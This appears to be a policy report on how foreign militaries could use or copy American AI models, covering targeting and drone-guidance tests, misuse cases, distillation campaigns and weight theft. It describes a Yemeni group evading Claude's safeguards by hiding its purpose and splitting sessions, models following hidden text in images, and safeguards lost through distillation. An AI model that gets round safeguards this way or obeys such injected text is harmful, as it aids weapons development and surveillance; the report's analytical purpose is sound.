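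Old information can be as dangerous as false information. The US military used Maven, an AI-enabled Palantir system that combines many kinds of data for commanders, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). One strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians. The military still listed the site as an IRGC facility, and Maven returned it as a recommended target, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, which cites Bloomberg. But the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame the people who did not correct the data.

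### How well models find people

*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports tests of whether models could do the work of a targeter, an analyst who identifies and then locates a person or thing of interest. It compares several of Anthropic's models with Chinese open-weight ones.

In one test, models had to work out which accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belonged to the same person, and whether that person was worth investigating. The 200 tasks were set in imaginary protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Anthropic scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

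F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 score is 1. The message-sorting model above, with 4.5 percent precision and 95 percent recall, would score about 0.09, because F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low.

Mythos Preview did best at both parts. China's Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the leading models on easy and medium tasks, but fell behind on hard ones, where the people were better at covering their tracks. A person would need two and a half hours just to read the roughly 37,000 words in a typical task. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes on average. However, an AI model wrote the posts, and they sounded artificial, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how any of them would do with real people.

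The next test used 6,000 real photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Models had to estimate where each was taken, without search tools or hidden location data. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, meaning half its estimates were closer than that. Top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street-level images, have a median error of 151 km. The comparison is rough because the players saw different images and could look around within each scene.

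Anthropic then gave the models a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users and asked where they lived. The posts came from a public 2010 dataset with the names removed. To check that the models had not memorised the answers, the company also tested them with only the users' pseudonyms, and the models did no better than if they had always guessed New York.

At least one of the six models placed 135 of the users, or 8 percent, within a kilometre of home. Most of those people had revealed where they lived by mentioning a street, a bar or a student hall. For 17 of them, hints such as slang, local sports teams and bus lines were enough. Anthropic thinks another 23 were lucky guesses.

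| Measure | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: median error | 37 km | 47 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Photos placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 23.1% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Posts: median error | 20.1 km | 20.9 km | 21.7 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |

The models perform almost equally well on text but very differently on photos. An intelligence service that wanted to find people from their posts would lose little by using Kimi K3, which it could run privately. GLM-5.2, also Chinese, did about as well as Sonnet 5.

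An error of 20 km is small enough for choosing a city to search, but too large for aiming a weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests mostly involve people in large cities and do not show whether a model could locate a military unit in the countryside in near real time, which is what an army at war would most want to know. But Anthropic also limited the models' searches to protect the users' privacy, and expects that the models would have done better without those limits.

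### Software for drones

Anthropic also tested whether models could write flight software for a simulated small drone. Each model wrote the code, was given the results of a test flight, and then had a fixed number of further flights to improve the code. The simulation included wind and imperfect sensors.

In the hardest of these tests, the drone started 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle on a road and had to hit it using a forward camera, motion sensors and a barometer. Opus 5 hit a brightly coloured parked car on 80 percent of launches, Mythos Preview on 70 percent, Mythos 5 on 53 percent, Kimi K3 on 15 percent and Sonnet 5 on 5 percent. When the car drove at normal road speed, Opus 5 hit it on 47 percent of launches and Kimi K3 on 1.6 percent. All the models nearly always failed against camouflage, decoys or a driver who tried to escape.

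Opus 5 seems to have done best because it worked more carefully. It wrote a small physics model of the drone and tested its code on that before using up a flight. It also changed about 9 percent of its code between launches, compared with 25 percent for Mythos Preview.

The models were better at dropping a payload from above. On a stationary target, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 landed essentially every drop within five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade, and Kimi K3 succeeded on 83 percent of flights. Against a target moving at three metres a second, Mythos Preview succeeded on 77 percent of flights, Opus 5 on 76 percent and Kimi K3 on 53 percent. With gusting wind and a weaving target, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 percent of flights and the others on under 10 percent.

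The last test involved interference with GPS, which is common in the war in Ukraine. When the signal disappeared near the end of a flight, Opus 5's software detected the loss and typically brought the drone to within 15 to 20 metres of its destination. Kimi K3's software kept relying on GPS and missed by more than 100 metres. All the models did badly when a false signal made the reported position drift slowly away from the true one.

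Opus 5 came first overall in all three drone tests, but it was not one of the two models that Lutnick restricted. He and his officials had focused on hacking, and the models that are best at hacking are evidently not always the most useful for drones.

Anthropic's tests did not measure how much the models would help a real weapons programme, and engineers who already have working guidance software might gain very little. The tests also used a simulator, which leaves out the vibration, cheap parts and bad weather that ruin real designs. But the tests could understate the models' usefulness, because the models worked without the internet or human help, which a real engineer would have.

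Anthropic designed these tests itself and ends its report by calling for democracies to protect their lead in AI chips, a policy it has long supported. Its results for Kimi K3 fit that argument because they make Chinese models look dangerous and behind. But it also published several unflattering results, in which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's own Sonnet 5.

### What the PLA has tried

Haver concludes that the PLA has designed intelligence tools with generative AI and has probably bought some. She relies on patents, purchasing records and the claims of Chinese suppliers. One supplier, TRS, says that the customers for its open-source intelligence model include "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities. TRS built the model on DeepSeek's technology and says it can answer questions, track targets and write reports.

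Another supplier, DataExa, advertises a "military large model" for more than 70 uses, including analysing intelligence and coordinating drone swarms. The company says it developed the model on a platform that included ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM, a model from an international research project.

These claims come from companies that sell the tools. Haver did not try to verify them and warns that the companies have reason to exaggerate. She considers it unclear how widely the PLA will use such tools or how well they will work. Much depends on whether the PLA can judge its own experiments honestly. In her worst case, officers mistake failed trials for successes, and the PLA introduces unreliable tools across its intelligence work.

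Her study dates from June 2025, so it doesn't cover the much stronger models that came later. The best public evidence on those models is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude.

### Intelligence and targeting work with Claude

GTG-17003 is the case in Anthropic's report that most resembles military intelligence analysis. A user in China, who claimed to edit an internal defence intelligence publication and lead a team of three, asked Claude about directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with beams of energy such as microwaves. The user was particularly interested in a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon that had become public only days earlier and was meant to stop swarms of drones.

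The user tried to work out which device generated the microwaves and who supplied it. Claude helped by ranking possible answers by probability and tracing who owned the likely suppliers. The user wanted to copy the weapon, find ways to counter it and compare it with Chinese systems. The work produced a 23-page report on a foreign military's microwave programmes, briefings with appendices of about 45 pages, and draft requests for a foreign military office to release documents under public disclosure rules.

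Anthropic says the methods met the standard expected of a state, but it does not name a state body. The briefings were for senior leaders in the Communist Party, the military or state security, so the team could have belonged to a military intelligence service, a civilian one or a research institute that writes for both. All the known sources were public. The team produced a set of reports, but outsiders do not know whether any leader read them or learned anything new from them.

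The GTG-17002 case is closer to choosing targets. A user in China built about 16 linked programs to plan how to jam an enemy's radars and suppress its air defences, and went through 12 versions with Claude's help. The software calculated what each radar could detect and how well jamming would work. It then ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming flights to them over a multi-day campaign.

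Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early warning radar, major air bases, and Patriot and Tien Kung batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles.

The link to a state body is firmer here than in the other weapons cases. Account data and the content of conversations connected the user to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, and Anthropic believes the user was a defence researcher. However, the academy is a research organisation rather than an intelligence service. Anthropic doesn't say that anyone there ordered the work, and it gives no evidence that a PLA unit has used the software. A researcher might build such a tool for a study or a war game, so the choice of Taiwan doesn't show that the PLA has adopted the plan.

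### Weapons and procurement

Anthropic's other four weapons cases have less to do with intelligence:

| Case | Work with Claude | Link to a state body | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-17001 | Specification and proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system | Probably a Chinese arms manufacturer hoping to supply the PLA Navy; Anthropic could not identify it | Documents and parts of the control software |
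| GTG-27005 | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Russian freelancers with ties to a university; they claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not verify | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| GTG-27006 | Buying goods with civilian and military uses for Russia through other countries | Self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau; some orders cited government or defence customers | One order described as already shipped |
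| GTG-87001 | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Group in northern Yemen; Anthropic names no organisation | One rocket test, which apparently failed |

The group in Yemen is the only one known to have fired anything. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid what the software was for and split the work into separate sessions. Within hours of the failed test, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service.

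The Russian freelancers designed their drones to pick targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They trained the recognition software on footage of combat in Ukraine and used a point in Donetsk region for demonstrations. Anthropic does not consider them a state entity, and eight of the nine accounts it linked to them were used only for ordinary freelance work.

The anti-torpedo and procurement cases mostly involved paperwork. GTG-17001 had Claude play a hostile reviewer and rewrote the proposal to address its criticisms. GTG-27006 used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, draft emails that hid who the buyers were, and explain to a superior how the scheme avoided European trade controls. Each email or price request looked normal by itself, which makes this kind of misuse hard for a developer to detect.

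As in the hacking cases, none of these users worked with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic closed their accounts when it found them, but by then some no longer depended on Claude. The group in Yemen had built simulation tools that run offline, and the Chinese researcher with the Taiwan scenario had connected the targeting software to a model on an internal network.

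## Can foreign militaries copy or steal American models?

A foreign military can copy some of an American model's abilities by training its own model on the American model's answers. Chinese military researchers have published a few small examples of this, using models that are now two to five years old, and Chinese AI companies have copied newer models on a far larger scale. An exact copy would require the model's weights, and the public accusations against these researchers and companies don't involve stolen weights.

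### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. For example, *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023) tries to use this method to produce a small model that can describe a piece of computer code in one sentence.

Researchers collected about two million short pieces of code from public projects and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to describe each in one sentence. They trained student models of several sizes on the pairs of code and description. The student model they recommend has 350 million weights and runs on a single graphics card, so its owner can use it on a closed network without sending code to anyone.

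During training, the student predicts the teacher's answer one word at a time (strictly, one token, which can be part of a word). The training software then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's words more probable. For an answer of n words, the usual measure of error is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A word that the student considered 10 percent likely adds 2.3 to the loss, and a word it considered 50 percent likely adds only 0.7.

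A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the original model gave to all the other possible words, so the new model learns more from each example. A customer with remote access normally sees only the text, and so needs more examples to copy a rival's model.

For hard tasks, people copying a model also want the teacher model's reasoning, the steps it writes before the final answer. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, so the student model learns more from the steps that lead to it. Anthropic now gives customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, partly to make copying harder, but several Chinese companies found ways to recover the full version.

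### What a copy keeps and what it loses

Narrow skills transfer well from large models to small ones. Su and McMillan found that their small student model could match GPT-3.5 at describing code. They also warn that a small model trained to imitate everything ChatGPT does will probably perform poorly on prompts unlike those in its training data.

Anthropic thinks copying a newer model's reasoning has broader effects. In its September 2026 report, the company says it found in experiments that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. The report doesn't give the results of those experiments, so it's hard to tell how large the effect was.

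The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Su and McMillan's student model was tiny, while a large AI company starts with a model that already contains a great deal of knowledge and mainly needs training to use it better. Even so, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that copied models don't match the full performance of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

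A copied model can easily lack the original developer's safeguards. Someone who copies a model by training a new one on its answers doesn't get the filters that block dangerous requests. The new model could learn to refuse such requests from examples of the original refusing, but whoever trains it can leave those examples out.

Those who copy a model can also add their own restrictions. Anthropic found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had asked Claude for censorship-safe ways to handle questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

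### What Chinese military researchers have published

In July 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that researchers linked to the PLA widely use distillation, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had already analysed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters checked these and added about two dozen cases with military links.

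The best-known paper is by researchers in PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Reuters says they used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run inside military networks. Sending GPT-3.5 the sensitive code itself would have been odd, because the researchers wanted their own model to avoid giving code to outsiders.

The abstract of *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests another explanation. It describes training an open-source model with 350 million weights on example answers from GPT-3.5, and doesn't mention military code. It also follows Su and McMillan's abstract almost sentence for sentence and gives the same model size.

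Su and McMillan had published their GPT-3.5 answers as a dataset, so the unit could have trained its model on public American data without querying GPT-3.5 itself. Reuters may have relied on details in the paper that the abstract leaves out. But if the unit did use the public dataset, blocking Chinese accounts would have made no difference.

It's also unclear whether Unit 96941 belongs to a military intelligence service. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) says only that it may be part of the PLA Rocket Force, whose units have cover numbers beginning with 96. Both could be right, since a missile force also needs intelligence.

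The other cases vary a good deal, and several name no American model:

| Researchers | What they did | American model named |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | Trained a small model to describe code | GPT-3.5 |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | Trained a small model to reason in steps | InstructGPT |
| North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry | Generated data to train a classifier for monitoring social media | Claude 3 Haiku |
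| PLA National University of Defense Technology | Shrank an image model so that drones could use it without communications | None |
| PLA Academy of Military Sciences | Ran a target-recognition model on field hardware in simulated naval operations | None |
| A state-owned electronics group's smart city institute | Shrank security models to identify faces from street cameras | None |

The drone and naval projects are the closest to combat, but neither is evidence that the PLA copied an American model. Engineers often distil their own large model into a smaller one that fits on a drone.

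The researchers who did name American models used old ones. In *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2024) wanted to transfer a large model's reasoning to a small one that would be cheaper to deploy. Cheung identifies the large model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in January 2022. The researchers had it answer each question eight times and corrected the weaker answers by hand. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, was the smallest model in its family.

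Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish research, so the papers show only the minimum the PLA can do now. Researchers who could copy GPT-3.5 in 2024 could presumably try the same with a newer model in 2026. But the papers don't show that these researchers have done so, or that any intelligence unit uses the results.

Some of Cheung's other examples fit the argument poorly. Cheung presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide distillation from the developer of the model being copied. The paper's title refers to a "backdoor attack in federated learning". In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model together. The researchers used distillation to hide tampering with the shared model, which has little to do with copying Claude or ChatGPT.

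A more relevant paper, by researchers from the PLA Cyberspace Force and the PLA Information Engineering University, studies how to remove watermarks from a model while keeping the abilities it learned from its teacher model. Watermarks are hidden patterns that let a developer recognise its own model or its output. The Cyberspace Force appears to run the PLA's technical reconnaissance bases, so this paper may be the collection's strongest link to military intelligence. However, Cheung doesn't say that the researchers removed a watermark from an American model. The references for this paper and two others also seem to be swapped in Cheung's notes, which makes all three harder to check.

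Chinese defence researchers have also studied American models to learn how to defeat or protect military AI, rather than to copy it. A group at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which has military links, tested whether text hidden in pictures of tanks and warships could mislead GPT-4o and two versions of Claude. According to Cheung, the models followed the hidden text. The research shows that the group could use American models.

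### What Chinese companies have copied

Companies have copied far more than these researchers did. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude. That same month, OpenAI told members of the House China committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models (Defense One, 2026).

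In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven companies:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
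| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total given |

At its busiest, Alibaba sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one request per account every 100 seconds around the clock. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three generations of its Qwen models.

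SenseTime bought some of its Claude exchanges from data vendors. These exchanges came from ordinary users who had reached Claude through intermediaries, which recorded the conversations and sold them. Anthropic can close a copier's accounts, but it can't take back a conversation that someone has already recorded. A military could buy such recordings too, without using Claude.

Zhipu's campaign was the most relevant to espionage. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public data on software flaws into practice hacking challenges and tried to collect Fable 5's solutions. Anthropic says that Fable 5's hacking safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu gave up on Fable 5. It then turned to another American company's best model for the solutions and used an older Claude model mainly to grade them.

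In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of trying to steal abilities from Fable. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot copying the Opus models, but the only attempt to copy Fable that it describes was by Zhipu. Kratsios may have had other information.

Anthropic counted the accounts and exchanges itself, and it has an interest in how people interpret the numbers. In its February post, it argued that China's fast progress doesn't show that the chip export limits Anthropic supports have failed, because much of that progress came from copying American models. But other American developers have also complained about attempts to copy their models.

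Some evidence also comes from Chinese models' own responses. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator, according to Cheung. These responses suggest copying, but a model can also learn such phrases from chatbot conversations posted online. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the US government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones.

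### What the US government says, and what China answers

Kratsios made the White House's main accusation on April 23, 2026, in memorandum NSTM-4. He addressed it to the heads of government departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes him as writing that foreign entities, mostly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models. He named no company. Newsday reports that the administration would work with American developers to identify such campaigns.

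A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would require a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies also listed which models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

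The agencies thought the companies had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. That is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them, because a government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it or received anything from it.

CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Cheung, who has little sympathy for the companies, considers its role in Chinese AI problematic but "not decisive". The difference matters because if American developers managed to stop the copying, companies that depend on it would fall behind, while those with strong research of their own would only slow down.

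China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Beijing has also accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and said American companies do similar things. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

In July, Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 through distillation and credited its own innovations. The denial predates Anthropic's September report, so it doesn't cover the newer claims.

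Some Chinese experts openly defend distilling American models. Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University, argues that American companies can't realistically enforce their terms against distillation, because copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does. Han proposes a law that would let Chinese companies distil foreign models for a fixed fee, even if the owners object.

### From a company's copy to a military intelligence service

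The September advisory treats the military danger as a consequence of China's general progress in AI. As Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* summarises it, better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. That's plausible, given military-civil fusion. But Alibaba's copying would have helped a military intelligence service only if the copying improved Qwen, the service obtained the improved version, and the improvement mattered for the service's work.

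There is little public evidence for the later steps. The clearest known use of a Chinese model by a military intelligence service is still LAMEHUG, the GRU-linked malware that used Qwen in 2025. The copying in the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic measured from May to July 2026 came too late to have contributed. Earlier copying might have contributed, but the malware's commands were simple enough that it would hardly have mattered.

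According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, then presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days.

Anthropic considers one of Moonshot's customers likely affiliated with the PLA. The customer loaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside PLA facilities, to find out whether that person was behaving abnormally. This looks like security or counterintelligence work, but Anthropic doesn't identify a unit or say what the customer did with the answer.

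DeepSeek also relayed requests from someone working with data from a Russian government agency linked to the Ministry of Defence. These requests contained working login details for a Russian government database.

Both users sent their data to an American company, though they probably thought they were avoiding American companies. The cases show that people with apparent military ties use commercial Chinese services for sensitive work, which makes it more believable that a company's model could reach a military user. They also give the PLA and the Russian military a strong reason to run models on their own machines.

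### Stealing the weights

An intelligence service that stole a model's weights would have the model itself, not the imitation that distillation produces. It could run as many copies as its chips allowed, train the model further on secret documents, or train it to stop refusing requests. The stolen model would also be ideal for training smaller ones, because the service could record the probabilities it assigned to every possible next word.

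The files wouldn't be especially large for stolen data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running it for many users would take a lot of expensive hardware, though a major intelligence service could probably find enough for its own analysts. The stolen copy would also fall behind as developers released better models, just as an open-weight model does.

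News reports sometimes confuse distillation with this kind of theft. The Washington Examiner wrote that foreigners were "cracking into the United States’s networks" to extract AI models, but Kratsios's memorandum was about proxy accounts and jailbreaks.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale for protection against theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five security levels, based on the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

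| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 should also be able to stop criminals and amateurs. The same intelligence service can be a threat at either of the top two levels, depending on how much effort its government is willing to make. If a developer were one of the GRU's many routine targets, SL4 might be enough. If Russia's leaders made stealing the weights a national priority, the developer would need SL5, which the RAND researchers didn't think a company could reach without government help.

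The levels describe likely outcomes but don't guarantee them. A developer at SL3 might keep its weights through luck or because no state tried to steal them, and one at SL5 could still lose its weights.

In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum directing agencies to protect frontier models from distillation and theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

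### Getting in through someone else's access

A service could also try to use a restricted model through an organisation that already has permission. A group on the chat service Discord reportedly used Mythos without authorisation. Semafor's June report about a China-linked group doesn't explain how that group gained access, so there is no good basis for connecting the two cases.

Limiting a model to trusted partners reduces the number of users, but outsiders could gain access through any one of those partners, so the combined risk can be high even if each partner is careful. Suppose each of the roughly 200 firms that had Mythos Preview in early June 2026 had a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of losing control of its access in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

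Criminals have already targeted these partners and suppliers. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic describes as financially motivated, stole data from hotel booking and financial technology companies and demanded money for it before turning to the AI industry. It stole API keys from one supplier. These are codes that let a customer's software use a model and identify the customer to bill. In a later campaign, the group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

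The group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says they all failed. Anthropic doesn't link the group to the Russian government, but criminals who gained access could sell it to an intelligence service.

The stolen keys belonged to customers, and Anthropic says the group never got into Anthropic's own systems. But a stolen key is useful even if it gives access only to the ordinary models. Anthropic sees the customer's name on requests made with the key, so a spy who bought it could look like a legitimate company until the owner noticed.

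## How much would American models add to what these services already have?

Restricting an American model denies a foreign service only the advantage that model has over whatever the service would use instead. The PLA would mostly use Chinese open-weight models, which its buyers already ask for by name. By most measurements in 2026, the best of these performed like American models from four to eight months earlier.

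### Uplift and marginal uplift

Uplift is how much a model improves the speed, scope or quality of someone's work. If a team of analysts can read 100 reports a day unaided and 1,000 with a model, the uplift is 900 reports a day. Marginal uplift is the part gained by using one model instead of the best alternative the team already has. If the same team could read 950 reports a day with a free Chinese model, an American model that gets it to 1,000 has a marginal uplift of only 50.

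The effect of restricting a model depends on its marginal uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a service already has, rather than on its raw capability. Withholding a model that is superb at finding software flaws does nothing if the PLA has already downloaded one that is just as good. Anthropic made a similar argument in June when it pointed out that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the results Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5.

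How much an American model would add also depends on the task. It would add little to working out where people live from their posts, but a lot to working out locations from photos. In Anthropic's location tests, Kimi K3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview with posts, but its typical error with photos was ten times larger.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation in November. They spent seven months on it, largely looking at American companies that use Chinese models, such as Airbnb and DoorDash. But they also went through PLA purchasing records, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of these:

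- In October 2024, a buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use.
- In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- On July 10, the PLA specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice network for hackers. The model had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

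Other notices asked for Kimi and MiniMax models. All of these are Chinese model families with downloadable weights, which suits closed networks.

The notices show demand but don't show live use. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, though their report has a classified annex that may contain more information.

In the July notice, the PLA asked for DeepSeek, although CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at the time. The buyer may have written the requirement months earlier, or cared more about price or about which chips the model runs on. But a buyer who passes over the best free model may also care less about an American model's extra abilities than test scores would suggest.

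The committees also found that people linked to the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, a cyber intelligence unit, had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company. According to IANS, the committees did not say what the visitors discussed, so the visits may not have involved obtaining a model. Still, this is one of the closest publicly known links between a leading AI developer and a unit that probably counts as military intelligence.

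Older purchasing records suggest that the PLA's interest is broad. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These range from command systems to hacking, surveillance and targeting, and the paper treats them as evidence of priorities and ambitions. The requests predate DeepSeek's R1 model, which brought Chinese AI to wide attention in January 2025, so they can't show how the PLA would choose between current Chinese and American models.

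Some analysts draw stronger conclusions than procurement records alone support. According to SpaceDaily, an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation report concluded from procurement documents that the Chinese military was already using DeepSeek. That is plausible, since the model is free and easy to install, but a purchase notice is weak evidence of use. Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who worry about Chinese AI often mistake "ambitions as achievements".

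PLA researchers have built on American models before. In June 2024, Academy of Military Sciences researchers and their university colleagues described ChatBIT, an intelligence model based on Meta's Llama and trained further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce them once the weights were public. The same researchers would have much less reason to choose an American open-weight model today, because Chinese ones are better.

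### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They take an open-weight model, find the closed model that performed about as well, and count the time between the two releases.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model, released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability, which puts it six months behind. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which puts it four months behind. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall.

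UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports similar results for hacking. It estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a running list of its estimates called *Open-weight models*. The list includes an October 2026 finding that Zhipu's newer model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. Epoch AI estimated the lag in overall ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

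Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research non-profit that rates models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models complete half the time. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

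| Estimate by | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
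| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models, length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

### Why the figures differ

A model can be close to the frontier at one kind of task and far behind at another. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a Claude model released five months earlier. But in the simulated company network, where a model has to plan over many steps, V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that wasn't at the frontier even when it was new.

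The choice of test matters even more. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on the same benchmarks:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both models get nearly everything right on the first two tests, so those tests can show almost no gap. PortBench is hard, and CAISI has never published it, so no developer can have trained a model on the questions. An average weighted toward old public tests will make Chinese models look closer to American ones than an average weighted toward new private tests.

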